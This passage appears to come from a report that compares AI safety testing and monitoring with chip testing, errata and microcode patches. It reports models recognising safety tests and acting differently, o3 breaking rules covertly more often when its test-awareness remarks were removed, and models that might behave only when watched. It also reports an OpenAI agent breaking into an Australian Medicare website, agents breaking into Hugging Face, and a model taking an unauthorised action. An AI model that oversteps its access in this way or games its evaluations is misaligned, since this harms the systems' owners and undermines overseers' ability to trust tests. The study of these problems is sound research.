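Outside researchers can use a less accurate version of the method with public data. Predictions based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions based on recent private data.

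Tests built from past use don't cover abilities the old model lacked, because people used it only for what it could do. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show the method would work after a sudden change in what models can do. OpenAI's long-running model brought such a change. Its predecessors stopped when something blocked them, so records of their sessions would contain few situations in which a model had been trying to get past a restriction for an hour. Limited internal use is one of the few ways a developer can get its first data of that kind.

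### Models that recognise tests

Even a well-chosen test can mislead if the model behaves differently because it recognises the test. The most direct way to measure this recognition, called evaluation awareness, is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test or from real use. Researchers usually report the result as an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen real one. A model that guesses scores 0.5, and one that always ranks the test transcript higher scores 1.

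*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model was asked up to five questions per transcript, chosen because they worked well for that model. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family. Li and colleagues built on a study by Needham and colleagues (2025), which reported scores of up to 0.83 across 1,000 transcripts, and 0.95 for transcripts of AI agents at work. The two studies used different transcripts, so comparing their scores doesn't show how much awareness grew.

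Some apparent awareness of being tested may be a reaction to writing style. Li and colleagues found that every judging model rated conversations with Claude models as more like real use than conversations with GPT or Gemini models. Which model wrote the replies accounted for about 11 percent of the variation in scores for real conversations, when it should have accounted for none.

Williams and colleagues found a much larger difference between OpenAI's own tests and real traffic. GPT-5.2 classified 98.9 to 100 percent of transcripts from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with only 5.38 percent of real conversations. It seemed to rely largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Developers could presumably remove some of these signs easily.

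A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested unprompted, or act on it. Models do think about it unprompted. Li and colleagues cite a finding by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about evaluations in up to a third of some test runs. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 privately reasoned about oversight or grading in 62 to 76 percent of alignment test runs but only 0.12 percent of real conversations.

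In its June 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic describes the model recognizing a safety test. In a simulated pharmacy, a system was about to dispense a blood thinner at ten times the normal dose. The model called the situation "a classic agentic safety test" in its reasoning, worked out what the test was probably measuring, and chose its action based on that.

A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it in its output. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models (2026)* found that a simple statistical classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of each of six open-weight models, with an AUROC above 0.7 in every case.

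Researchers have some evidence that AI models behave differently when they recognise a test. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which training reduced the rate of covert rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 model from 13.0 to 0.4 percent. The training also made the model comment more explicitly on being tested. Covert actions increased when the researchers removed these comments from the model's reasoning and decreased when they added them. Some of the improvement may therefore have depended on the model recognising that it was being tested.

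Anthropic tried something similar with Mythos 5 by suppressing the internal activity it associates with evaluation awareness. Several kinds of misbehaviour became modestly more common. The company remains fairly confident in its tests, partly because the effect was small and partly because its earlier models behaved in real use much as it expected from the tests. That confidence is probably reasonable for ordinary misbehaviour. The earlier models' record is weaker support for tests of extreme situations, because those situations rarely or never occur in real use and Anthropic has little to compare the tests with.

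In its report on Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic declined to publish full results from three invented scenarios involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime (quoted in Willison, 2025). The model had often commented that it was probably in a test, so Anthropic didn't trust its behaviour to be representative.

Recognising a test doesn't always make a model look safer. In its report on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes cases in which the model took an unauthorised action while its internal activity suggested that it considered the situation fake. A developer therefore can't assume that the true failure rate is higher than the measured one.

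Using real data reduces the problem. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 flagged simulated conversations as tests at a rate within a factor of 2.6 of its rate for real ones. But GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations, whereas a new model tested before release has to continue its predecessor's. Li and colleagues found that differences between model families persisted even after a model had rewritten the last nine messages of a conversation.

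Agents are harder to test realistically because their work depends on files and websites that change. An unreleased model can't safely act on the live versions, so Williams and colleagues had another model simulate them. At first, a GPT-5.4 judge comparing a real session with a simulated one mistook the simulation for the real session 11.6 percent of the time. The team then gave the simulating model the original session, a copy of the code from the time of that session, examples of past responses and read-only access to some network services. The rate rose to 49.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected if the judge couldn't tell the two apart.

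Anthropic had mixed results with test scenarios based on its engineers' real coding sessions. Mythos 5 showed less awareness of being tested in these scenarios than in invented ones. By one measure of internal activity, the scenarios were comparable to real sessions, but by two other measures the model was still markedly more suspicious of the scenarios. The three measures agreed only weakly, so it isn't clear that they measure the same thing.

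The UK government's AI Security Institute has tried to find out what makes a model suspect that it is being tested. Its researchers took tasks from their own real use of a coding agent and ran them in a test environment, according to the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026). The test remains representative if the task itself arouses suspicion, since it would probably do so in real use as well, but the test is misleading if only the environment does. This comparison may be impossible for the most dangerous situations. Anthropic notes in its report on Claude Sonnet 5 that some high-stakes situations may have no real transcript to start from.

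Chip testing has no counterpart to evaluation awareness, because a chip doesn't detect whether it is being tested and adjust its output. Test conditions can hide a chip's bug, for example when engineers turn off power saving to read a signal, but the engineers know what they changed and can change it back. For AI developers, evaluation awareness is a strong reason to watch real use, where they can directly observe the behaviour they care about.

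### Changes after the test

A test result describes a particular model with particular instructions and tools, and developers often change these after release. Williams and colleagues tracked rates of misbehaviour week by week and found that, for a typical kind, the rate varied more during a single model's life than between that model and the next. For the kinds that varied most, the difference between models was larger. They caution that OpenAI was also updating the models' standing instructions and making other adjustments during these periods, so they can't separate the causes. Whatever the cause, a rate measured on launch day can become out of date.

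People also use a model differently over time. New applications, world events and the seasons alter the mix of conversations, and a new connection to an outside service can put the model in situations that no earlier user could create. Updating the model can also introduce new failures, as when an OpenAI update in 2025 made GPT-4o excessively flattering.

Businesses that build on a model also write their own instructions for it, and a developer can't test them all. Jones and colleagues tried to forecast the effects of such instructions. They had a model write 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants with different jobs and personalities, then gave it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. They used a small sample of the instructions to predict the highest probability of a bad answer under any of them, and their predictions for individual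 questions were off by 0.05 on average. The result is encouraging, but a model's answers to such questions may not match what it would do with real tools.

A model that kept learning from its users would be even harder to test. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that current testing depends on developers freezing a model before they evaluate it. Users then get the model that was tested, until the next update. With *continual learning*, the model's parameters would change during use, and the evaluation would gradually go out of date.

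The essay describes a hypothetical coding assistant that learns from user satisfaction. Some users object when it refuses a request, and most of them have legitimate reasons. The assistant gradually learns to refuse less often, although nobody attacked it or decided to change it. A developer can delete a harmful note that a chatbot has stored about a user, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful lesson from a model's parameters.

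When the essay appeared in January 2026, the most advanced models did not yet use continual learning at scale. If they begin to, both monitoring and testing will become more important. The essay proposes measuring how far a model has drifted from the version that evaluators tested, and evaluating it again when the drift exceeds a limit. The essay also warns that a model which learns from everything might learn from the evaluations how to pass them.

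### What testers can provoke first

Testers don't have to wait for a user to make a dangerous request. They can write a thousand requests for help with a biological weapon before release and see which ones work. Suppose one real conversation in ten million contains a serious attempt to get such help. A random sample of a million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of including one. A developer that relied on monitoring might discover the weakness only after the model had helped someone.

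Williams and colleagues, who argue for tests based on ordinary use, also say that traditional evaluations remain crucial for this purpose. They suggest that future simulations could include more of the conversations likely to go wrong and then correct the estimated rates for this overrepresentation. This would still miss dangers that arise only from a new ability, because the old conversations wouldn't trigger them.

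Testers can also examine versions of a model that no customer will get. Anthropic runs some of its biological weapons tests on a version without the usual safeguards, to learn how much the model could help someone who got past them. Monitoring a well-guarded model after release wouldn't reveal this until the safeguards failed.

Jones and colleagues note that a deliberate search for failures can turn up some too rare ever to occur in use and miss others because testers looked in the wrong place. Tests can also do harm. OpenAI's model published its code during an evaluation. Anthropic has raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", a change it discussed in its August 2026 risk report and attributes to incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. Testers can provoke a dangerous failure safely only if the test environment can contain the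 model.

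## Noticing failures in use: monitoring and staged rollout

Real use exposes failures that no tester thought of, but a developer can fix only the ones it notices. A failure reaches more people the more heavily the model is used, the longer the failure goes unnoticed, and the longer the repair takes. Monitoring can help the developer notice failures sooner, and staged rollout keeps use low in the meantime.

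### How developers watch a model in use

The fastest method is an automated classifier, a program (often a smaller AI model) that scores each conversation or action for a particular kind of misbehaviour. It can run while the model is working and can block an answer or pause a session. But someone has to define the misbehaviour beforehand, so classifiers mostly find kinds of failure the developer already knows about.

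Monitoring for rare failures also produces many false alarms. Suppose a model misbehaves in 3 of every 100,000 conversations, and a classifier catches 99 percent of these and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. In 10 million conversations, it would flag 297 real failures and about 10,000 harmless conversations. Only about one in 35 flagged conversations would be a real failure, and a person or another model would have to pick it out.

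A developer can look for patterns that nobody has defined in advance by having a model summarise conversations and group them by topic. Analysts then read about the groups instead of individual conversations, which protects users' privacy. Anthropic does this with a tool called Clio. Rao and colleagues quote warnings from Clio's makers that it can't establish what a user intended and that its findings may not apply to other AI systems. Summaries also lose detail, so analysts could easily miss a failure that affects only a handful of conversations in a large group.

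Users can report failures, but participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops said people tend to ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy. Someone harmed by an answer a model gave to somebody else may not know a model was involved.

After a serious incident, engineers search the records to find out what the model did and whether it did the same thing elsewhere. They can do this only if the developer kept the right records, much as chip engineers can read only the signals that a designer wired up for observation.

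### Finding failures from users' reactions

OpenAI has tried to find unknown kinds of misbehaviour by looking for conversations that upset people. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes the steps:

1. OpenAI takes past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allow it to use their data to improve its models.
2. AI models acting as judges look for conversations in which the user's mood got worse. Some users complain openly, while others just become more discouraged.
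3. The judges consider whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might explain the change. They describe the problem and quote evidence for it.
4. The judges group their findings to reveal common problems.

The judges work on old conversations, so they can discover a failure but can't stop it as it happens.

Conversations in which the mood got worse were about twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave. Sheahan doesn't give the underlying rate of violations, so it isn't clear how many conversations the judges have to read to find one.

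In one example, a user asked ChatGPT for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data, but the request could have meant either some cells or whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted whole rows, without asking which the user meant or making a backup. The user ran it and lost all their data. Sheahan notes that this mistake would have been hard to detect without the user's angry reply.

In another example, ChatGPT polished a message asking someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The judge selected the conversation because the pleas for money looked like signs of the user's own distress. Sheahan calls this "a fortunate catch", since the likely victim was someone outside the conversation.

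OpenAI checked the method by comparing three of its models. The judges found, for example, that GPT-5 had a less conversational tone than GPT-4o but made fewer untrue statements, which matched earlier reports from users and OpenAI. The check is sensible, but it shows only that the judges can detect differences people already knew about.

OpenAI also tested the judges on a set of conversations with more problems than usual. GPT-5 did better than the older o3, and o3 better than o1, at finding real problems without false alarms and at matching human experts' severity ratings. Sheahan expects this kind of monitoring to keep improving as models do. That seems likely for ordinary mistakes, but more capable models may also make mistakes that are harder to spot.

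The main weakness is that the method only catches failures that make a user unhappy. Someone who enjoys a model's flattery or believes its false answer may leave satisfied. An agent that works alone for hours may have no user watching.

### What practitioners told NIST

Rao and colleagues, whose workshops drew about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten US federal agencies, divide monitoring into six categories.

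| Category | Question | One reported obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Correct answers to compare with arrive late, cost a lot or don't exist |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Logs are scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people and of high quality? | Developers know little about who the users are or what they intend |
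| Security | Is the system secure against attack and misuse? | A model may behave differently when it is being watched |
| Compliance | Does the system follow the relevant rules? | The rules are complicated and keep changing |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Developers struggle to track the effects of open-weight models |

Other obstacles apply to every category. Practitioners said they had no agreed standards for what to measure, and one said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". Monitoring costs money and needs staff who are hard to hire. Companies under competitive pressure have little reason to pay for it, and even less reason to tell others about the incidents they find.

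A single company may also lack some of the information needed to notice a failure. A business that builds a product on a model knows its customers but may not know much about the model, and the model's developer doesn't know what those customers do with it. Privacy promises can prevent the two companies from sharing their logs.

Developers may also have to accept slightly less capable models or higher running costs to keep AI agents easy to monitor. Rao and colleagues cite a prediction by Baker and colleagues that this "monitorability tax" will be necessary. Chipmakers already make a similar trade-off by reserving part of every chip for debugging hardware.

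Rao and colleagues report what practitioners said and don't measure how common each problem is. Still, a developer that tested less and monitored more would be relying on a practice that many practitioners consider immature.

### What monitoring cannot see

Some failures would escape even a well-funded monitoring team because they leave nothing unusual in the log. If a model gives the wrong dose of a medicine and the user believes it, the log contains an ordinary question and a confident answer, and a reviewer would have to know the right dose to see the problem. A model might also hide its misbehaviour deliberately. Rao and colleagues cite researchers who worry that models could cooperate when they expect someone to be watching and pursue other goals when they think they are unlikely to be caught.

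Harm can also happen outside the conversation, or long after it. A user may act on bad advice weeks later and never mention the result to the model. If a model slightly harms thousands of people, each conversation may look too minor to investigate.

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it on a private machine and send nothing back, so the developer has no log to search. The developer may hear about a failure from the news or a researcher, or may never hear about it.

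Developers can also fail to monitor activity that they were able to monitor. METR reported in October 2026 that outside testers had found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents.

### Silent errors in data centres

For about a decade, companies with large data centres have dealt with *silent data errors*, in which a chip gets a calculation wrong but the program finishes normally, with no crash or warning. The usual cause is a manufacturing defect in an individual chip that the factory's tests missed. *On the Vulnerability of FHE Computation to Silent Data Corruption* (2026) lists design bugs and temporary disturbances as other possible causes.

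These errors can do damage before anyone suspects the hardware. Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) describes an error that led to missing rows in a database, and reports that such problems can take months to debug. Programmers usually assume that the processor is working, so they first look for a mistake in their own code.

Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, estimate that about 1,000 of every million chips in Google's data centres cause silent errors. The figure ranged from 318 to 1,857 across 11 computing platforms. About 5,000 chips per million had a defect of some kind but passed the factory's tests, whereas the industry expects 500 at most.

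Meta's rate appears to be similar, at about one machine in 1,000 according to *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026). Both companies can count only the defects they find, and Mitra and colleagues describe their numbers for individual platforms as a lower bound.

A defective chip can work correctly for weeks. When Google tested processors it knew to be faulty, the median rate was 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 1,200 hours. If errors came at random at that rate, a three-day test would have about a 6 percent chance of catching an error.

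Unsurprisingly, Google finds most of these machines after they have started work. For one common type of server, a few days of testing between installation and first use caught 12 percent of the defective machines. Later tests on machines that were idle or temporarily out of service found another 29 percent. Google found 49 percent by following up suspicious events and 10 percent through checks that programmers had built into important software.

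Google found 88 percent of these defective machines in service, but this is weaker evidence for relying on monitoring than it may seem, because the factory had already tested every chip and these percentages leave out the defects it caught. Google also found almost a third of the 88 percent through deliberate tests that it ran after the machines entered service. Still, no early test could have caught every defect, because some chips work properly at first and then deteriorate. These made up 29 percent of the chips that Google sent back to manufacturers for detailed analysis, although it hadn't chosen those chips at random.

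Mitra and colleagues write that finding a defective machine costs more at each successive step, and that ideally the manufacturer would catch them all. Proving that a chip in service is defective can take experts several months. Manufacturers couldn't reproduce the fault in 36 percent of the chips that Google sent back.

Dixit, Boyle and colleagues (2022) explain in *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* that silent errors leave no record in system logs, so engineers have to look for them. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021) describes the basic technique, which is to run calculations with known answers and compare the results. Meta has measured how long it takes to search a whole fleet of machines.

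Meta (2025) describes two tools for testing machines already in use. Fleetscanner tests machines during maintenance and takes 45 to 60 days to cover the whole fleet. Ripple runs tests lasting from milliseconds to seconds alongside a machine's normal work and covers the fleet in days.

A single pass doesn't find every defect, however. VentureBeat's *How Meta detects and mitigates silent errors* reports that, for one family of defects, Fleetscanner needed six months to reach 70 percent coverage, while Ripple needed 15 days. But 23 percent of the coverage came only from Fleetscanner, and 7 percent only from Ripple. Meta still listed both tools in 2025.

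Engineers are also trying to turn ordinary programs into tests. *ITHICA* (2026) adds automatic checks to individual instructions. These checks rely on the most troublesome defects giving inconsistent results, and they outperformed the industry's standard checks on real faulty hardware.

AI developers could similarly keep asking a model questions with known answers after its release. This would help them notice when an update or a changed instruction has made the model worse. It would help less with open-ended requests, which have no single right answer, and the model might recognise the questions as tests.

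The comparison with defective chips is also limited because every copy of an AI model has the same flaws. Google can remove one bad machine and keep using the rest. An AI developer that confirms a failure in one copy knows that all the others have it too, so it has nothing to switch to unless an earlier version is free of the problem.

### Processor bugs in Firefox crash reports

Some of the best public evidence about processor bugs comes from Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser. When Firefox crashes, users can choose to send Mozilla a report. Gabriele Svelto, the engineer in charge of Firefox's stability, wrote on the social network Mastodon in January 2026 that his team found two or three processor bugs a year in these reports before 2020 and now finds dozens. The number jumps when a new processor design comes out and falls as updates to the processors reach users.

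A reader asked whether Mozilla was just getting better at finding bugs or was seeing more of them because more processors were in use. Svelto replied that some of his work on detecting hardware problems was ten years old and that the recent numbers were "really on another level". His reply doesn't rule out either explanation, and his counts are informal, but they show that a company with enough users can find faults in a product it didn't make.

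Crash reports can also reveal the conditions that trigger a fault. According to TechSpot's *Intel Raptor Lake CPUs crashing more frequently*, Svelto could tell from the reports alone which European countries were having heat waves in July 2025. Most of the reports came from computers with Intel's Raptor Lake processors, which have timing and voltage problems that get worse in the heat. But one very common failure can make others harder to notice. TechRadar's *Firefox engineer warns Intel Raptor Lake CPUs are crashing more often* says that Mozilla had to switch off a bot that filed crash reports automatically, because it was finding almost nothing but Raptor Lake crashes.

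Mozilla has had to weigh privacy against detail too. In a separate thread about faulty memory, Svelto wrote that about 25,000 of the 470,000 crash reports from one week showed signs of a bit-flip, in which a stored 0 becomes a 1 or the reverse. Because Mozilla designed the reports to be untraceable to particular users, he couldn't tell directly whether many computers had crashed once or a few had crashed repeatedly. A quick memory test on users' machines found one hardware fault for every two crashes that his team blamed on a bit-flip.

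A business that uses models from several AI developers might be in a similar position to Mozilla. It could compare how often each model fails at the same work, which no single developer can do. But Mozilla learns about processor bugs because they crash the browser. If a processor gives a wrong answer and Firefox carries on, nobody sends a report. Similarly, users don't report a model's wrong answer if they believe it.

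### The Medicare breach

Even when a developer finds a failure, the people affected may not hear about it for some time. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

*OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of an incident with an experimental model. The company was training and evaluating the model, which it didn't intend to release and which lacked the full safeguards of its public products. The model's task was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. When it had trouble finding the figures, it gained non-public access to a site, ran commands and retrieved internal files. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the model accessed anyone's medical records.

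Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and messages that the government released:

| Date (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the site | 0 |
| August 12 | OpenAI has documented the breach internally by this date | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the site | 83 |
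| September 11 | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| September 15 | The agency confirms that the site has a security flaw | 88 |

Detection therefore took up to 54 days. OpenAI then took at least another 29 days to tell the agency, which it did by emailing an address meant for tips from the public. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after that email.

The two delays had different causes. OpenAI already had records of what the agent had done, but it found the breach only when it searched billions of old training and evaluation runs. It ran that search because its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company had also missed warning signs before that incident. A better automatic alert might have shortened the 54 days considerably.

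No alert would have shortened the next 29 days, because OpenAI already knew. The flaw in the website probably remained during that time, and others could have found it. Incident-reporting laws are one way to shorten this second wait.

The agent's activity had affected four Australian agencies. OpenAI notified two of them on September 10, one on September 18 and the last on September 24, about six weeks after finding the activity (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*).

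The company's account also changed. Its first email to Services Australia said that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but its later public statement said that the model had retrieved some. A prompt warning may have to go out before investigators know everything, but this one was late as well as incomplete. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and admitted that it should have handled its response better.

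The public never used the model involved, so OpenAI could not have caught the breach if it had started monitoring only after release.

### How staged rollout limits failures

At each stage of a rollout, the developer watches for problems before widening access. Internal use can be the first stage, as it was for the long-running model that OpenAI paused.

Software companies already do much of this automatically. @Scale's *Making Deployments Safe At Meta* explains that each system at Meta has its own list of measurements, with thresholds that determine whether the system is healthy. Standard measurements include processor use, memory use, crashes and error rates. An AI developer needs these too, but they may miss dangerous advice, because a model may use no more memory to give it than to give good advice. The developer also needs measures of the model's behaviour, which are much harder to automate.

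A simple formula shows what staging can achieve. If a model fails in a fraction *f* of uses, and people use it *u* times a day, it fails *f* × *u* times a day on average. The failures continue until someone discovers the problem and repairs it. So, counting from the first failure:

expected failures before repair = failure rate × uses per day × (detection delay + repair time)

Suppose a model completes 100,000 test runs without a failure. Under the rule of three, its failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000. At that rate, the model would fail 300 times a day with 10 million daily uses. If discovering and repairing the fault took three days, there would be 900 failures. With a billion daily uses, there would be 90,000 over the same three days.

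| Uses per day | Failures in 3 days | Failures in 54 days |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (a small stage) | 9 | 162 |
| 10 million | 900 | 16,200 |
| 1 billion | 90,000 | 1.62 million |

The numbers are only illustrative, apart from the 54 days, which is how long the Medicare breach may have gone unnoticed. They show that a developer can make up for slower detection by restricting use, and that a good monitoring system quickly loses its advantage when a model goes straight to a billion uses a day.

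The formula treats the detection delay as fixed, but the delay usually gets longer when fewer people use the model. If monitoring catches one failure in 50, the model will fail 50 times on average before the developer notices, whatever the size of the rollout stage. Those 50 failures take about four hours at 10 million uses a day and almost 17 days at 100,000.

Staging therefore reduces the number of failures that occur after people notice a problem, while they investigate and fix it, but not the number needed to notice it. To get that benefit, the developer has to keep the stage small until someone notices the problem. OpenAI planned to widen access to GPT-6 Astra over a matter of days, which is long enough to catch common failures but not ones that take weeks to notice.

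### What a small stage leaves out

A rare failure may not occur during a small rollout stage. If a model fails once in 10 million uses, and its first stage has 100,000 uses a day for a week, the chance of seeing even one failure is about 7 percent. The developer would probably see no failures and widen access. At a billion uses a day, the model would then fail about 100 times a day.

A longer stage would help with that problem, but not with differences between early and later users. Developers often give a new model first to organisations they trust, which have little reason to attack it. A criminal who wants to misuse the model may wait until it is available to everyone. The failure rate in the formula could then be close to zero during the first stage and much higher afterwards.

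For example, in 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to a few partners doing defensive cybersecurity work. This limited the number of people who could misuse the model and gave defenders a chance to repair software before attackers had a similar tool.

But partners doing defensive work can't show how well the model would resist thousands of anonymous users trying to get round its safeguards. Anthropic could learn from these partners how useful the model was and what mistakes it made in honest work. To find out how it would respond to attackers before they had access, the company would need testers to imitate them.

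## Publishing and repairing defects: errata, microcode patches and model updates

In 1994, Intel kept quiet about a fault in its newest processor and had no way to correct the chips it had sold. Replacing them cost $475 million. The episode led Intel to publish lists of known defects and to build processors it could patch after sale.

### The Pentium division bug

Intel's Pentium processor, launched in 1993, divided numbers faster than its predecessor because it worked out two binary digits of the answer at a time instead of one. At each step, it looked up the next part of the answer in a table built into the chip. Five of the table's 2,048 entries contained 0 instead of 2. A division that used one of these entries gave a slightly wrong answer without warning.

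*How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?* (Gwennap, 1994) gave owners a test they could run in a spreadsheet. They divided 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 and then multiplied the result by 3,145,727. The answer should be 4,195,835, but a faulty Pentium gave 4,195,579.

Intel blamed the Pentium's division bug on a script that had left out five entries while copying a table onto the chip. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) reports that the table, read off a Pentium under a microscope, is missing 16 entries, in a pattern that suggests a mathematical mistake instead. Eleven of the missing entries did no harm because no division could reach them. The Pentium had a circuit for testing this table, but it checked only that the chip contained the values Intel intended, and those values were wrong.

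Intel's testers found the bug in mid-1994, after the chip had gone on sale. The company considered it trivial, corrected the design for future chips and didn't tell customers. In October, a mathematics professor named Nicely noticed wrong results in his research on prime numbers. Intel's support line dismissed his report, so he emailed computer magazines and other people in the field, and by late November CNN was covering the bug. Intel then offered replacements but tried to limit them to customers who needed very accurate arithmetic.

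Whether that was reasonable depended on how often the bug would affect ordinary users. Intel's estimate was very different from that of IBM, which sold computers containing the Pentium.

| | Intel | IBM |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a division goes wrong | 1 in 9 billion | 1 in 100 million |
| Divisions a spreadsheet user does in a day | 1,000 | 4.2 million |
| Average time between errors | 27,000 years | 24 days |

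(Intel's figures actually give about 25,000 years, but the difference hardly matters here.)

Intel had assumed that every possible pair of numbers was equally likely to be divided. IBM Research (1994) objected that people don't divide random numbers. A computer can't store most decimal fractions exactly, so 4.1 minus 1.1 comes out slightly less than 3, and dividing by a number just below 3 can trigger the bug. IBM estimated that about 1 in 1,000 divisors calculated this way could trigger the bug, and that each of these would give a wrong answer for about 1 in 100,000 of the numbers it divided. Together, these estimates imply a wrong answer in about 1 in 100 million such divisions.

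That made errors 90 times as likely as Intel had said. The rest of the disagreement, a factor of 4,200, came from how many divisions each company assumed a user would do. IBM, which made a competing processor, assumed that a user would spend 15 minutes a day recalculating spreadsheets, at almost 5,000 divisions a second. Gwennap called this reasoning "transparently fallacious", because a recalculation mostly repeats the same divisions and gets the same answers. But Gwennap didn't think the bug was harmless for everyone. An engineer whose simulations did 100 million divisions a day could expect a wrong result about every three months.

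*Intel's $475 million error* mostly sides with Intel, partly because Nicely seems to be the only person who noticed the bug in real work. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the error was usually in the ninth or tenth digit, where few people would look. Other users could have had wrong results without knowing.

IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers on December 12. A week later, Intel agreed to replace the chip for anyone who asked. Gwennap had estimated that Intel had shipped four to five million faulty chips and that recalling them all would cost more than $1 billion. Intel spent less than half that amount, presumably because many owners never asked for a replacement.

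Intel was probably right that most customers would never be affected, but by then few people trusted its estimate. Microprocessor Report's *Intel's Handling of Bug Is Real Problem* argued that users might have accepted Intel's analysis if the company had reported the bug promptly. Any owner could also see the fault at home, because the same two numbers gave the same wrong answer every time.

### How a microcode patch works

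A processor carries out simple instructions directly but breaks complicated ones into a series of small steps, called microcode. The Pentium stored its microcode in permanent memory. Its successor, the Pentium Pro of 1995, also had a rewritable memory with room for 60 steps. Intel had planned to use this memory only for debugging, according to Gwennap (1997), but after paying for the division bug it decided to make the feature available for chips already sold.

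Patching such a processor works like this:

1. When the computer starts, its start-up software (the BIOS) tells the processor where to find the patch.
2. The processor decrypts the patch and copies it into the rewritable memory.
3. A short routine in the patch stores the addresses of the faulty microcode in special "match registers". It can also switch off some of the processor's features.
4. Whenever the processor reaches one of those addresses, it jumps to the replacement steps and then returns to the original microcode.

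The permanent microcode still contains the bug, and even a warm reset (a restart without cutting the power) generally clears the patch from the rewritable memory, according to Intel's *Microcode Update Guidance*. The computer therefore has to load the patch again each time it starts. Intel prefers the start-up software to do this, because the processor can then apply the patch before running its first instruction. The operating system can load a newer patch soon afterwards.

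A repair therefore reaches a chip only if somebody installs it on the computer. Intel writes the patch, but a computer maker or operating system developer usually has to distribute it, and the owner has to accept it. Still, patches have become a normal part of how processors work. coreboot's *Microcode updates*, a guide for developers of start-up software, warns that newer Intel computers can hardly start without one.

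A patch can also be hard to undo. Each patch generally includes all the earlier ones, and some prevent the processor from loading an older version. Intel warns that patches may slow the computer.

Intel has used microcode patches for problems as different as the Spectre security flaw and incorrect voltages. But patches can't fix many bugs, because many parts of a processor don't use microcode, and neither did most instructions on the Pentium Pro. Gwennap wrote in 1997 that patches couldn't fix a large majority of bugs. Intel admitted that the Pentium's division bug was one of them, so the company would have had to replace the chips even if their microcode had been patchable.

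When a maker can't correct a faulty feature, it can often switch the feature off. Engineers dealt with one fault in the Pentium 4 by disabling prefetching, in which the processor fetches data before a program needs it. The chip then worked correctly, but more slowly than the one customers had paid for.

### What share of bugs could a patch fix?

In the 2000s, researchers reviewed lists of known processor errors to see how many a maker could repair after sale. *Patching Processor Design Errors with Programmable Hardware* (Sarangi, Narayanasamy and colleagues, 2007) classified 63 errors in AMD's 64-bit processors and 109 in Intel's Pentium 4 by the workarounds then available.

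| Available workaround | AMD64 | Pentium 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up software, mostly microcode patches, with every feature left on | 14% | 28% |
| Changes to the operating system or other software | 13% | 7% |
| Switching off or avoiding a feature | 42% | 27% |
| None | 25% | 34% |

The small remainder is mostly errors too minor to need a workaround. For AMD's chips, switching something off was by far the most common repair.

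The researchers thought makers could do much better by adding a small programmable circuit to each processor. Many bugs occur only when several events happen close together. After discovering such a bug, the maker would send customers a "fingerprint" listing the events and the time within which they had to occur. When the circuit detected that combination, the processor could discard its latest work and try again, insert a pause, or hand control to supervising software. Otherwise, the processor would run at normal speed.

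In *Patching Processor Design Errors*, an earlier paper on part of the same project, Narayanasamy, Carneal and Calder calculated that the circuit could detect 78 percent of the AMD errors and 69 percent of the Pentium 4 errors by watching a common set of signals. It could correct about the same shares without disabling any features. Sarangi and colleagues estimated that if makers also disabled features where necessary, only 5 percent of the AMD errors and 17 percent of the Pentium 4 errors could not be handled. The circuit would take up less than 0.1 percent of the chip's area.

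As with debugging hardware, designers would have to choose the signals in advance. Sarangi and colleagues tested whether this was possible by deriving rules from seven older processors and using them to choose signals for new ones. The resulting circuits covered more than 95 percent of the errors they could have covered if the designers had known the bugs beforehand. The new processors' bugs mostly involved the same kinds of events as the older ones'.

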